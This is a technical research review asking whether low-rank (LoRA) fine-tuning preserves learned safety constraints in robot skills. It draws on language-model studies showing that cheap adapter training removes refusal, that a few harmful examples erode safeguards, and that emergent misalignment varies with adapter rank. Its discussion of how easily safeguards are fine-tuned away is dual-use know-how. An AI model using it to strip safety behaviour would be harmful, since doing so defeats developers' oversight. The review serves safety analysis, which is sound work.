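Most of LoRA's apparent advantage in the second row probably reflects a failed run of full fine-tuning. The final success rate over five tasks was 7.3%, so the four earlier tasks averaged at most about 9% at the end. Adding the 40.9 points of forgetting gives an average of at most 50% just after training on each task, below the model's starting 56.9%. Full fine-tuning was therefore making the model worse even at the task it was being trained on. It used the same learning rate as LoRA, and a lower one might have prevented the collapse. The small model also collapsed. By the same arithmetic,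 it averaged at most 28% just after training, down from 66.8% at the start. Only the model trained on demonstrations clearly learned its tasks and then forgot them.

A further comparison separates the effect of LoRA from the effect of low rank. With adapters of rank 512, forgetting was 0.6 points, almost as low as with rank 32. The rank-512 updates spread over about as many directions per layer as those from full fine-tuning (303 against 325, by the paper's measure of effective rank), but they were much smaller. The nuclear norm, which measures an update's total size by summing its singular values, averaged 0.42 for rank 512, 0.48 for rank 32 and 4.31 for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues put more weight on how unevenly full fine-tuning changed the layers, some of which underwent very high-rank changes. Both explanations fit the data, and in neither is low rank the reason for the reduced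 forgetting.

Their explanation of on-policy learning matters more for constraints. Training on a demonstration pushes the model towards the demonstrated action, however unlikely the model was to choose it. On-policy learning only changes the probability of actions the model already tries, so its behaviour changes gradually. This helps protect abilities that the new reward doesn't cover.

Restricting fine-tuning to small adapters probably wouldn't protect a speed limit built into a frozen skill. A "drive" skill that passes people at 0.1 metres per second will sometimes go 0.15 while exploring. If that leads to more deliveries, training makes 0.15 more likely, and the next round of exploration starts from there. The speed rises gradually, and nothing in the method keeps it within the limit.

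Near-zero forgetting in a model with 7 billion weights may not carry over to a walking or driving skill in an ordinary skill library. Hu and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly learning a new task disturbs the weights that earlier abilities depend on. The score was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. The networks that Lyngset and colleagues adapted are about an eighteenth the size of that small model.

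### Do the standard benchmarks hide forgetting?

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, argue that benchmarks such as LIBERO make robot models look more resistant to forgetting than they are, because the tasks are so similar that practising a new one also refreshes the old ones. The models may also have been trained on the benchmark tasks originally, so a high score may reflect only that earlier training. Researchers also rescale the robot's actions using statistics from the whole series of tasks, including ones the robot hasn't reached yet, and these statistics wouldn't be available in advance for a robot in use.

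The five training tasks in the spatial suite differ only in where a black bowl starts. In each one, the arm has to pick up the bowl and put it on a plate. Hu and colleagues partly answer the objection that the tasks are too similar with their tests in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen where the tasks included closing a drawer and pressing the button on a coffee machine. Forgetting there was −0.1 points, but the final success rate was only 29.5%, so there was less performance to lose.

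Zhu and colleagues ran their own tests on real robot arms. They trained π0.5, a model with about 2.7 billion weights, on five tasks for one arm: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. A separate series used two arms for tasks such as folding a T-shirt. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps. By the end of the one-arm series, scores on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 81.0 points, and the model could no longer hang up the cup at all. The average drop in the two-arm series was 68.6 points.

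These results contradict the LIBERO figures less directly than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights and used demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues used demonstrations in simulation, forgetting reached 78.7 points, even though they kept the rest of their method. Both groups therefore found that learning from demonstrations one task at a time causes severe forgetting. Neither group tested whether LoRA with on-policy learning would still limit forgetting on real robots with more varied tasks.

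The resistance to forgetting reported in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) depended on experience replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the training on each new one. When a fifth of the old data was included, average forgetting was −1.6 and 2.7 points for two large models and between 12.7 and 24.5 points for three smaller ones. Without replay, the large models forgot between 56 and 76 points on the two suites tested. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on real robot arms, scores on earlier tasks rose slightly with replay instead of collapsing.

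Liu, Kim and colleagues found that a little retraining quickly restored skills that seemed lost, which suggests that the models had kept much of the underlying knowledge. Retraining is useful when a robot forgets how to stack bowls, because someone will notice the problem and fix it, but it helps less when a robot forgets to brake, because people may notice only when it fails to slow down for someone.

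### When the reward pays for breaking a limit

All these studies of adapted skills and robot models measured completed tasks, reward or falls. A robot could score perfectly on these measures even if it had lost its speed limit near people, because none of the tasks required one. Zhou and colleagues point out more generally in their survey that a robot can retain its task performance without retaining its safety.

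A direct test would train only adapters on a skill that has a learned constraint, with a reward for breaking that constraint. A short search found no such experiment, though one may exist. *HazardArena* (2026) is partly similar because it tests four robot models in hazardous situations, three of them with LoRA adapters. But its main training data consist only of safe demonstrations, so the training does not push the models toward unsafe behavior.

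Some evidence comes from full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained a simulated agent to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then fine-tuned it on a lake with the holes in different places. On the original lake, the share of crossings without a fall then dropped from 100% to 10%. The agent lost a learned constraint even though fine-tuning didn't reward it for falling into the old holes.

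The experiment closest to the hospital robot's problem is by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They rewarded a simulated two-legged runner for speed and set a safety limit of about 3.2 metres per second. Every million time steps they removed or restored a leg, so the runner had to keep adapting. They also ran a four-legged version. The violation cost in the table is the total time spent above the limit.

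| Training method | Violation cost, two legs | Violation cost, four legs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed only | 7,368 | 9,181 |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 6,423 | 11,062 |
| The same again, with a penalty for speeding | 393 | 312 |

Elastic weight consolidation protects old abilities, but it did little or nothing to enforce the speed limit. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, had also found that the runner went as fast as it could regardless of the limit. Adding a penalty for speeding cut violations by more than 90%, but also reduced the two-legged runner's reward by about a fifth. These experiments show how strongly a reward for speed works against a limit. They don't show a learned constraint eroding, because without the penalty the runners had never learned to stay within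 the limit.

Another of the group's tests did involve a constraint the robot was learning. A simulated arm had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. One training method, constrained policy optimisation, applied the mug rule throughout, but violations still jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the same task came up a second time. Elastic weight consolidation with a penalty for tipping the mug avoided the jumps, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85%.

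Coursey and colleagues also tried a method similar to freezing the safe parts of a skill. It discouraged changes to the weights that had mattered most while the robot was within its limit, and allowed freer changes to weights associated with violations. The violation cost was 6,294 for the two-legged runner and 11,209 for the four-legged one, almost the same as with ordinary elastic weight consolidation. Rewarding speed could still change the robot's behavior through any weight left free to change, and an adapter adds more such weights.

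## Does safety behaviour in language models survive adapter-only training?

Safety behaviour in language models does not survive adapter-only training on harmful data. It often survives training on harmless data, but engineers can't rely on this because the outcome varies with the model, the data and how researchers measure safety. These results matter for robots because many groups have run equivalent experiments on language models, while experiments that reward an adapter for breaking a robot skill's constraint are hard to find.

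Researchers study refusal, a constraint that chat models learn when developers train them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Refusal is easy to measure: researchers give a model several hundred harmful requests and calculate its refusal rate, the share it declines. There are also many adapters to study. For *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected the settings of 49,982 adapters from Hugging Face, a public library of models, and 48,007 of those adapters used LoRA.

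### Harmful data

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) was an early demonstration that adapter-only training can remove most of a model's refusals. Meta had trained the 70-billion-weight chat model extensively for safety, and it refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%). After LoRA training that cost less than $200, it refused 5. It kept its general ability, scoring 0.63 on a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.62 before. It also refused fewer requests related to copyright, which the training data did not cover.

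Newer models are no more resistant. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a specific and convincing answer. For each model and method, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the highest harmfulness score among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Training on harmful data produced an average score of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. Larger size didn't help, and under LoRA a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion version. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that a small adapter also undoes the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

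The *TamperBench* figures are deliberately worst cases, in which an attacker picks the best of many attempts. Some of the models also had weak safeguards to begin with (one from Mistral scored 0.64 before any tampering). But the figures leave little doubt that an adapter has enough capacity to remove refusal while the original weights stay frozen.

The damage can also spread beyond the area an adapter was trained on. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained LoRA adapters on harmful answers from one narrow area at a time. Each area combined a subject (medicine, finance or sport) with a type of request (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). The bad behaviour spread readily to other subjects and less readily to other types of request. If robots are similar, a "drive" skill that learns to rush past people on one ward will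 probably do the same on other wards. In the same study, the damage was easy to reverse, since training on good answers from almost any area brought harmful behaviour close to zero.

### A few harmful examples in ordinary data

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards by accident, because harmful examples can get into ordinary training data unnoticed. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) mixed harmful examples into a general dataset at shares of 1% to 9%. After standard fine-tuning, models complied with harmful requests at high rates whatever the share. Hossain and colleagues ran a weaker version of their LoRA attack, with less training and a harmful share of 2%. Before the group tuned its defences against that attack, three models scored between 0.39 and 0.56, compared with more than 0.8 under the full-strength version.

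Robot models face the same risk. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that these models typically learn from demonstrations from many sources, some possibly unvetted. A few recordings of a human operator steering the robot quickly past a bystander could have a similar effect to a few harmful answers in a chat dataset.

An older result suggests that LoRA may be more sensitive to such examples than full fine-tuning. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its developers had built it by fine-tuning a language model that already refused most harmful requests. Zong and colleagues compared versions trained on the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They then removed 247 training examples that an automatic classifier had flagged as unsafe, and trained the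 models again. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that each model followed.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.3% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 13 billion | 0.4% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more efficiently from small amounts of data, so it picks up a few hundred bad examples more easily. That fits the table, where the gap between the methods nearly disappears once the bad examples are removed. It fits their second test less well, because removing them barely narrowed the gap. The 13-billion-parameter model complied with 14.5% of unsafe questions after LoRA and 10.0% after full fine-tuning, compared with 10.5% and 6.5% when the data was cleaned.

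More recent comparisons don't show a consistent difference. The *TamperBench* averages are almost identical, and in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), full fine-tuning on harmful data left a Llama model with a refusal rate of zero. Small gaps may also come from the learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. LoRA initially scored about 2 points lower, but when each method used the learning rate that suited it, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which the paper's test counts as equivalent. The task measures whether a model recognises harmful prompts, not whether it refuses them, but the result is still a reason to doubt gaps of a few points between the two methods, whichever scores higher.

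### Harmless data

The results are much less consistent when the training data contains nothing harmful. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA training raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the worst damage after training on instruction following and common sense.

Taraghi and colleagues trained four chat models on ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train few parameters, and analysed 235 of the resulting models. The share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. LoRA mostly preserved safety or slightly improved it. The choice of base model mattered more than the training method, and only Google's Gemma became significantly less safe. Answers about fraud and adult content became less safe, while answers about malware became safer. In a smaller set of runs, training on programming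 data did lower safety significantly.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) examine why such findings disagree and point out that researchers often choose their experimental settings arbitrarily. For example, two well-known methods for protecting safety during LoRA training were tested with adapters on different layers and with different ranks, learning rates and lengths of training. The tests also used different harmful questions and different automatic judges to grade the answers.

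Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead chose settings as an engineer would, keeping the version that did best at the new task. They trained four models with LoRA on harmless tasks and gave each model 1,840 unsafe requests. The table shows the share of responses that Llama Guard, the model used as the judge, labelled harmful.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
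| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School arithmetic | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements. The two highest figures probably overstate the loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models had lost the ability to hold a conversation and tended to answer everything, including the harmful requests, with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

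The length of training and the choice of harmful test questions could also reverse a study's conclusion. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would report more damage. After arithmetic training, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of questions and less safe on another.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same arithmetic problems caused a substantial loss of safety in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, though a smaller one than harmful data caused. In the table above, by contrast, the harmful share for Llama 8B rose by less than 2 points. *RefusalGuard* and *HyperSafe* both propose repairs, and a repair is easiest to demonstrate when the damage is large.

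Training a model on safe responses can make it less safe, even when only an adapter is trained. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train three models on about 28,000 safe responses that a stronger model had given to harmful requests in ten languages. On new requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen. A slight rise for Llama was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the damage to long, nuanced responses that discuss a harmful subject without quite helping, and removing these from the training data reduced or even reversed it. An engineer who adds demonstrations of careful driving to a robot's training data therefore still has to check that the robot drives carefully afterwards.

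### Does the result carry over to robot skills?

LoRA does the same calculation in a language model as in "drive". If an adapter can cancel refusal in a model with 70 billion weights, the formula also allows one to cancel a brake in a network with a few hundred thousand. Some robot controllers are even more similar to language models, such as OpenVLA, which generates movements as a series of tokens, the way a language model generates words.

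Researchers usually removed refusal with training aimed at it, whereas most robot training isn't aimed at a constraint. This weakens the comparison when the robot's new task has nothing to do with its constraint, such as learning to dock more precisely. Experiments on harmless data are a better guide in that case, and in those experiments refusal often changed by only a few percentage points. Even a change that small may be too large. After arithmetic training, Llama 8B's share of harmful responses rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. If the hospital robot's rate of failing to slow down rose in the same way, and it passed 200 people a day, it would fail to slow down for about 14 of them instead of 10.

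If a reward for deliveries per hour favours breaking the braking constraint, training on it weakens that constraint much as harmful data weaken a language model's refusals, even when the engineers have good intentions.

Robots also often learn from rewards, while most of the language experiments trained models on written examples. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) suggests that this difference could matter. The experiment switched off a model's refusal and then trained the model further. Supervised training on general data largely brought refusal back, though only about 0.1% of the data were explicit refusals. Reinforcement learning left refusal switched off, even though harmful answers earned low rewards. The paper doesn't formally compare the two methods, but it describes the reward as a much sparser signal. Reinforcement learning also has few refusals to reward when a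 model almost never refuses.

By the same logic, reinforcement learning might be slow to remove refusal from a model that almost always refuses, because the model would produce few harmful answers to reward. A speed limit lacks this protection because ordinary exploration already includes slightly higher speeds, which the reward can reinforce. So motor constraints are probably easier to weaken than refusal because they are continuous. And if a robot has stopped slowing down altogether, a penalty added later may take a long time to work.

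A better reason for caution is that refusal may be unusually shallow. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on a single direction inside the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that a LoRA adapter can add refusal with negligible loss of general ability, which suggests that refusal is fairly separate from the model's other abilities. A constraint that shares most of its weights with steering and balance might take much more training to remove. Engineers therefore can't use the language results to predict how quickly a robot would lose its constraint. The results still show that a robot could lose it, and the brake in the worked example was as simple as refusal.

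Refusal can depend on the form of the answer. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78.0% of harmful questions about images when it replied in words, but only 9.7% when it had to point to something in the image. A robot model built on a chat model that refuses well may therefore still act on harmful instructions, even before anyone adds an adapter. Engineers can train a robot model to refuse through its movements. In some *HazardArena* runs, the training data pair unsafe instructions with movements where the arm starts the task, approaches the object and then returns to a safe position. This is the robot behaviour most like refusal, so the language results probably apply to it more directly than to a speed limit.

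The comparison with robots is weakest for constraints that help a robot do its task, such as keeping its balance, because training on the task tends to preserve them. Ordinary training doesn't support refusal in this way, because a chat model can answer ordinary questions without it. Evidence about refusal is therefore of little use for predicting whether an adapted robot will stay upright. Slowing down near people, however, makes the task take longer, so ordinary training supports it even less than it supports refusal.

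## Does a lower rank protect a constraint better?

A lower rank protects a constraint only if removing the constraint takes more directions than learning the new task. This condition is an inference from the LoRA formula, not an experimental finding. Simple constraints, such as the hospital robot's brake, probably don't meet it. Misbehaviour rose with rank in one experiment on language models and fell in another.

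### When could a low rank help?

Suppose an adapter needs at least rank 2 to learn the new task and at least rank 6 to remove the constraint. An engineer can then choose rank 4 and get a skill that learns the task but can't lose the whole constraint. If the two numbers are swapped, any adapter large enough to learn the task is also large enough to remove the constraint.

The brake is the worst case because a single direction cancels it. This makes c equal to 1, so the only lower rank is 0, which means having no adapter.

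An adapter that learns a new task may need no extra rank to remove the brake as well. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to slow down on bends so that parcels don't slide. In the one-layer version of "drive", an adapter can do this by adding −0.3t to the speed, which is a rank-1 change. Also adding 0.9p cancels the brake. The combined change, −0.3t + 0.9p, still has rank 1 because it affects only the speed output, so a rank-1 adapter can learn both.

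A constraint that involves several inputs and outputs is harder to remove. Suppose "drive" also steers away when someone is at the robot's side. Cancelling both reactions takes rank 2, because they depend on different inputs and affect different outputs. A rank-1 adapter can cancel only one. If the reward is for deliveries per hour, training will favour cancelling the brake, because braking slows the robot more than a small swerve does. The low rank then protects only the steering reaction.

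Some evidence suggests that a low rank helps when a constraint is spread over many layers. *SPQR* (2025) tests whether image generators stay safe after further training on harmless data. Safety got worse as the LoRA rank rose from 4 to 8 to 16. The paper's explanation is that some safety methods spread their effect over many layers, so an adapter that can change the weights in only a few directions can't disturb much of it. But training on harmless data doesn't reward a generator for becoming unsafe, so this result is weak evidence about a robot that gets more reward by not braking.

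### Two experiments with opposite results

**Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that a language model acquires from fine-tuning on harmful examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code. Two 2026 studies measured how it changes with adapter rank.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found that misalignment rose with adapter rank. They trained Gemma3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights that accepts images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers to questions about the people shown. They then asked it 250 questions about unrelated images, and a second model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 (none) to 100. The average score was 1.37 before training. After training, it was 39.12 at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256.

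The result depended heavily on the test. On 150 questions without images, the rank-8 model scored only 1.19 and the rank-128 model scored 41.19. An engineer who tested the rank-8 model on text alone would have concluded that the training did no harm.

Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite trend when they trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on insecure code. In their main comparison, LoRA gave 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning gave 0.3%. They also trained adapters of four ranks on the same data. Because models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions in code, the table shows the misaligned share of all answers and of coherent prose answers alone.

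| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

Each row comes from a single training run. The main comparison also used rank 32 and gave 3.4% rather than the 5.1% in this table, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The fall from 10.4% to 1.3% is less likely to be due to chance.

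Drake and Eberstadt's explanation fits the condition on n and c. A low-rank adapter can strengthen the model's existing tendency to misbehave, because that takes few directions, and doing so makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Learning to write insecure code without misbehaving in other ways seems to take more directions than a low-rank adapter has.

They tested this by pushing the original model's internal activity towards the tendency and measuring the error on the insecure-code examples. The error fell, while a push in a random direction made almost no difference. After full fine-tuning, pushing towards the tendency no longer helped, which suggests that the model had learned another way to do the task. The same pattern appeared in how each kind of training moved the model's activity. On a scale where 1 means a move entirely towards the tendency, the rank-1 adapter scored 0.17 and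 the rank-64 adapter 0.05. Full fine-tuning scored −0.10, a slight move away from it.

A low rank could do similar harm in a robot. The hospital robot could make more deliveries by learning to weave through crowded corridors, which is complicated, or by no longer braking, which is simple. A low-rank adapter may not be able to learn to weave. The main way left to earn more reward would then be to stop braking, so restricting the rank would make that more likely.

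### Why might the results differ?

The harm in the training data is plain in one study's racist answers but hidden in the other's insecure code, which contains no mention of its flaws. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned their model on openly bad medical advice and then kept only the strongest directions of the update, misalignment rose with the number of directions they kept, much as it rose with rank in Gulati and Raval's experiment. However, keeping more directions also makes the update larger, and they didn't train adapters of different ranks on the medical data.

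Explicit harm in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Drake and Eberstadt had the training examples rated for explicit harm from 0 to 100. Medical advice scored 48 and dangerous sports advice 66, yet after full fine-tuning the sports advice produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with about 22% for the medical advice. They suggest that misalignment depends on how close the training task is to the tendency the model already has. Their direct measure of that closeness was weak, so this remains a hypothesis.

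The size of the update may explain more. Standard LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, and Thinking Machines argued that dividing by r keeps the expected first update the same at every rank. Gulati and Raval set α equal to r, which cancels the division and makes the multiplier 1 at every rank. The table applies the same argument to three common scaling rules and shows how the expected first update grows with rank.

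| Scaling rule | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α/r, with α fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α/√r, with α fixed | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| α/r, with α equal to r | 1 | 16 | 256 |

By this calculation, Gulati and Raval's rank-256 adapter began with steps 32 times as large as the rank-8 adapter's. They trained for only 375 steps, using 1,500 examples, four at a time. The rank-8 adapter may have been less harmful simply because it had learned less by the time training stopped.

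*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a different account, in which dividing by r makes the effective update too small at high ranks and dividing by √r corrects this. Under either account, setting α equal to r makes updates larger at higher ranks. Drake and Eberstadt divided by √r, so if they kept α fixed, their high-rank adapters received updates at least as large as their low-rank ones, and smaller updates can't explain why misalignment fell.

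They also tested the effect of update size by penalising full fine-tuning for moving far from the original weights. Misalignment stayed at about 1% or less at every penalty strength, although the strongest penalties stopped the model from learning to write insecure code. Shrinking a full-rank update therefore did not reproduce the effect of a low-rank one, though each setting was run only once.

Other experiments change rank and scaling together, so they can't separate their effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a rank-1 adapter with α at 256 and rank-32 adapters with α at 64, which gives multipliers of 256 and 2 under the standard rule. The two setups also differ in learning rate and in how many parts of the model receive adapters. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses a cleaner design, varying rank with α fixed and then α with rank fixed.

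The model matters too. Drake and Eberstadt's smaller Qwen2.5 models gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. A Gemma model with 27 billion weights learned to write more insecure code but showed little broad misalignment. The fall with rank may therefore be specific to one large model. Gulati and Raval's model was much smaller and from a different family.

The two studies also measured different things. Drake and Eberstadt counted the share of answers that were both coherent and clearly misaligned. Gulati and Raval drew three answers to each question, kept the worst score, and averaged the worst scores across questions, so their figure of 39.12 doesn't mean that 39% of answers were harmful. They report the same trend when they average all three answers.

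The judge also had instructions to treat a wrong image description as a possible sign of misalignment, and to choose the higher score when in doubt. In one example, a rank-128 model described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture and scored 95. Some of the rise in scores with rank may therefore come from models that had become worse at describing images, which could also help explain why scores were so much lower on questions without images.

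One of the figures may be a mistake. The paper gives 39.12, with a margin of error of 1.51, both for a rank-8 adapter trained entirely on harmful data and for an experiment in which only 10% of the data were harmful. Two different experiments are unlikely to match that closely.

Most plausibly, rank changed how much Gulati and Raval's model learned from the harmful data, and which solution Drake and Eberstadt's model learned. If so, neither trend is a general rule. A low rank can limit damage by slowing learning, but so can training for less time or with smaller steps.

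### Why spare rank is a risk

An engineer might try to set the rank at exactly n, so that the adapter has no directions left over to damage the constraint. Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed this problem in their single-matrix model, in which training on a new task can damage an older ability. The model gives a bound on each side:

share of the new task left unlearned ≥ 1 − rank ÷ directions in the new task

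share of the old ability lost ≥ spare rank ÷ rank of the old ability

The second bound, which is new here, is less comforting than their upper limit on the loss because it implies that any spare rank does some damage in this model.

Suppose the new task occupies four equally strong directions. A rank-3 adapter leaves at least a quarter of the task unlearned, while a rank-5 adapter has one direction left over. That extra direction removes 1% of an old ability that has 100 equally strong directions, but all of an old ability that is a brake with a single direction.

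The range of safe ranks can be narrow even for more complicated abilities. In a simulation where the old ability occupied 15.5 directions, the adapter preserved it and learned the new task at some ranks, but a rank slightly above the right one caused a steep loss.

Adapters in real models seem to use their spare directions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 on the same safety data, and each used as many directions as its rank allowed. The extra directions did little harm, though very high ranks slightly weakened the safety improvement. The theory also describes training that continues until no further improvement is possible, so stopping early could preserve more of the old ability.

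Low rank suited Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments because the new behaviour, refusal, was simple and the old one, reasoning, was complicated. Among the ranks they tried on their 14-billion-weight model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between the two. When a frozen skill contains a constraint, the constraint is the old behaviour and may be very simple, while the new task may be complicated. If so, the engineer needs a higher rank to learn the task and has less room for error in choosing it.

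The same experiments suggest that removing a constraint can take very little rank. If adding BA to each adapted layer makes a model refuse, subtracting BA restores the old behaviour, and −BA has the same rank as BA. A constraint that engineers installed with rank-1 adapters can therefore always be removed with rank-1 adapters. Training might not find that exact change, but a limit on rank can't prevent it from doing so.

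### How much rank do robot skills need?

Most of the evidence suggests that removing a robot skill's constraints takes less rank than teaching it a new task. A rank limit would still be useful if the reverse were true.

Lyngset and colleagues compared ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 on their six robot-arm tasks. A run succeeded if the arm reached a 98% success rate within two million time steps. Rank 1 was consistently enough for four tasks: pressing a button behind a wall, hammering, opening a drawer and opening a window. Pulling out a peg and putting a ball through a hoop ("basketball") needed a rank of about 2 to 8. Many basketball runs failed at rank 1.

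The rank-1 runs also tended to take slightly longer on the easy tasks. Scaling, rather than rank, may explain some of the difference, because the Oslo adapters add BAx to the layer's output without dividing by r. Higher ranks therefore took larger first steps at the same learning rate.

For these skills, n is between 1 and about 8. It is 1 for the four-legged robot in *SLowRL*, since rank 1 restored its performance fastest. A brake with one direction has a c of 1, so any adapter with enough rank to learn these tasks would also have had enough to remove such a brake.

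Large robot models may need a much higher rank. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared π0, a vision-language-action model with 3.5 billion weights, with the language model LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B nearly matched full fine-tuning at rank 4 or 8, while π0 needed a rank of about 128. The rank π0 needed also varied by task.

Kim and colleagues also measured how many directions the updates used. An update's energy is the sum of its squared singular values, so strong directions contribute much more than weak ones. Capturing 99% of the energy took between 20% and 90% of the maximum rank, depending on the layer and the training data. The required rank was higher for a robot arm that π0 had never controlled than for one included in its original training.

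Spare rank is hard to avoid because layers need different ranks, but engineers usually give every adapted layer the same one. If one layer needs 128 directions and another needs 20, a uniform rank of 128 leaves 108 spare directions in the second layer. Kim and colleagues' method, LoRA-SP, starts with 128 directions and uses only the ones that matter for each input. This would reduce the spare rank, but LoRA-SP selects directions for their contribution to the task, so it could still select one that cancels a constraint.

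Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that a lower rank was enough for the same model. They trained π0 to do four assembly tasks with a real UR5e robot arm, such as inserting a bolt and pressing a bearing into its housing. Performance levelled off at rank 32, where the arm completed an average of 74% of the steps in each task, compared with 76% after full fine-tuning. They ran 20 trials per task for each setup, and none of the ranks from 8 to 256 differed significantly from full fine-tuning.

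Energy seems to overstate how much rank a task needs. Ferchau and colleagues analysed layers of π0 and found that capturing 95% of the full update's energy took an average of 441 directions in the part that produces movements and 1,402 in the language part. Rank 32 captured only about 57% and 37% of the energy in those parts, yet the robot worked almost as well as after full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a similar gap. By their measure, full fine-tuning for refusal changed most layers in roughly 40 to 100 directions, but rank 1 was enough.

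But in their main comparison, Ferchau and colleagues used rank-32 adapters for only part of π0. They trained every weight in the part that processes images, which accounted for about 415 million of the 496 million trainable parameters at rank 32. When they used rank-32 adapters there too, the completion rate fell to 43%. This may explain much of the difference from Kim and colleagues' figure of 128. The robot arm may also have mattered, because Kim and colleagues list the UR5e among the arms used in the original training of such models.

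Large robot models probably need far more rank than it takes to cancel a simple constraint. A rank limit might still help with a constraint spread over hundreds of directions. But no one can tell in advance whether a learned constraint is that complicated, and "slow down near people" sounds simple.

### Repeated updates can exceed the limit

A rank limit also applies to only one round of training. If engineers merge an adapter into the skill's weights and train a new one on top, the total change is the sum of the two updates. The rank of a sum can be as high as the sum of the ranks:

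rank(M₁ + M₂) ≤ rank(M₁) + rank(M₂)

After k rounds at rank r, the total change can therefore have rank as high as kr. A year of monthly updates at rank 8 can add up to rank 96. In a 400 by 400 layer, 50 such updates can reach rank 400, the maximum for that layer, so the rank limit on each update no longer restricts the total change.

Some training methods, such as *ReLoRA* (2023), repeatedly merge a low-rank adapter into a language model and train a new one, so that the combined updates can produce a high-rank change. Merging adapters can also raise the rank when that isn't the goal. Askin and colleagues repaired misaligned models by merging the harmful rank-32 adapter into the weights and training a new rank-32 adapter on good answers. The total change from the original model could then have a rank of up to 64 in each adapted layer.

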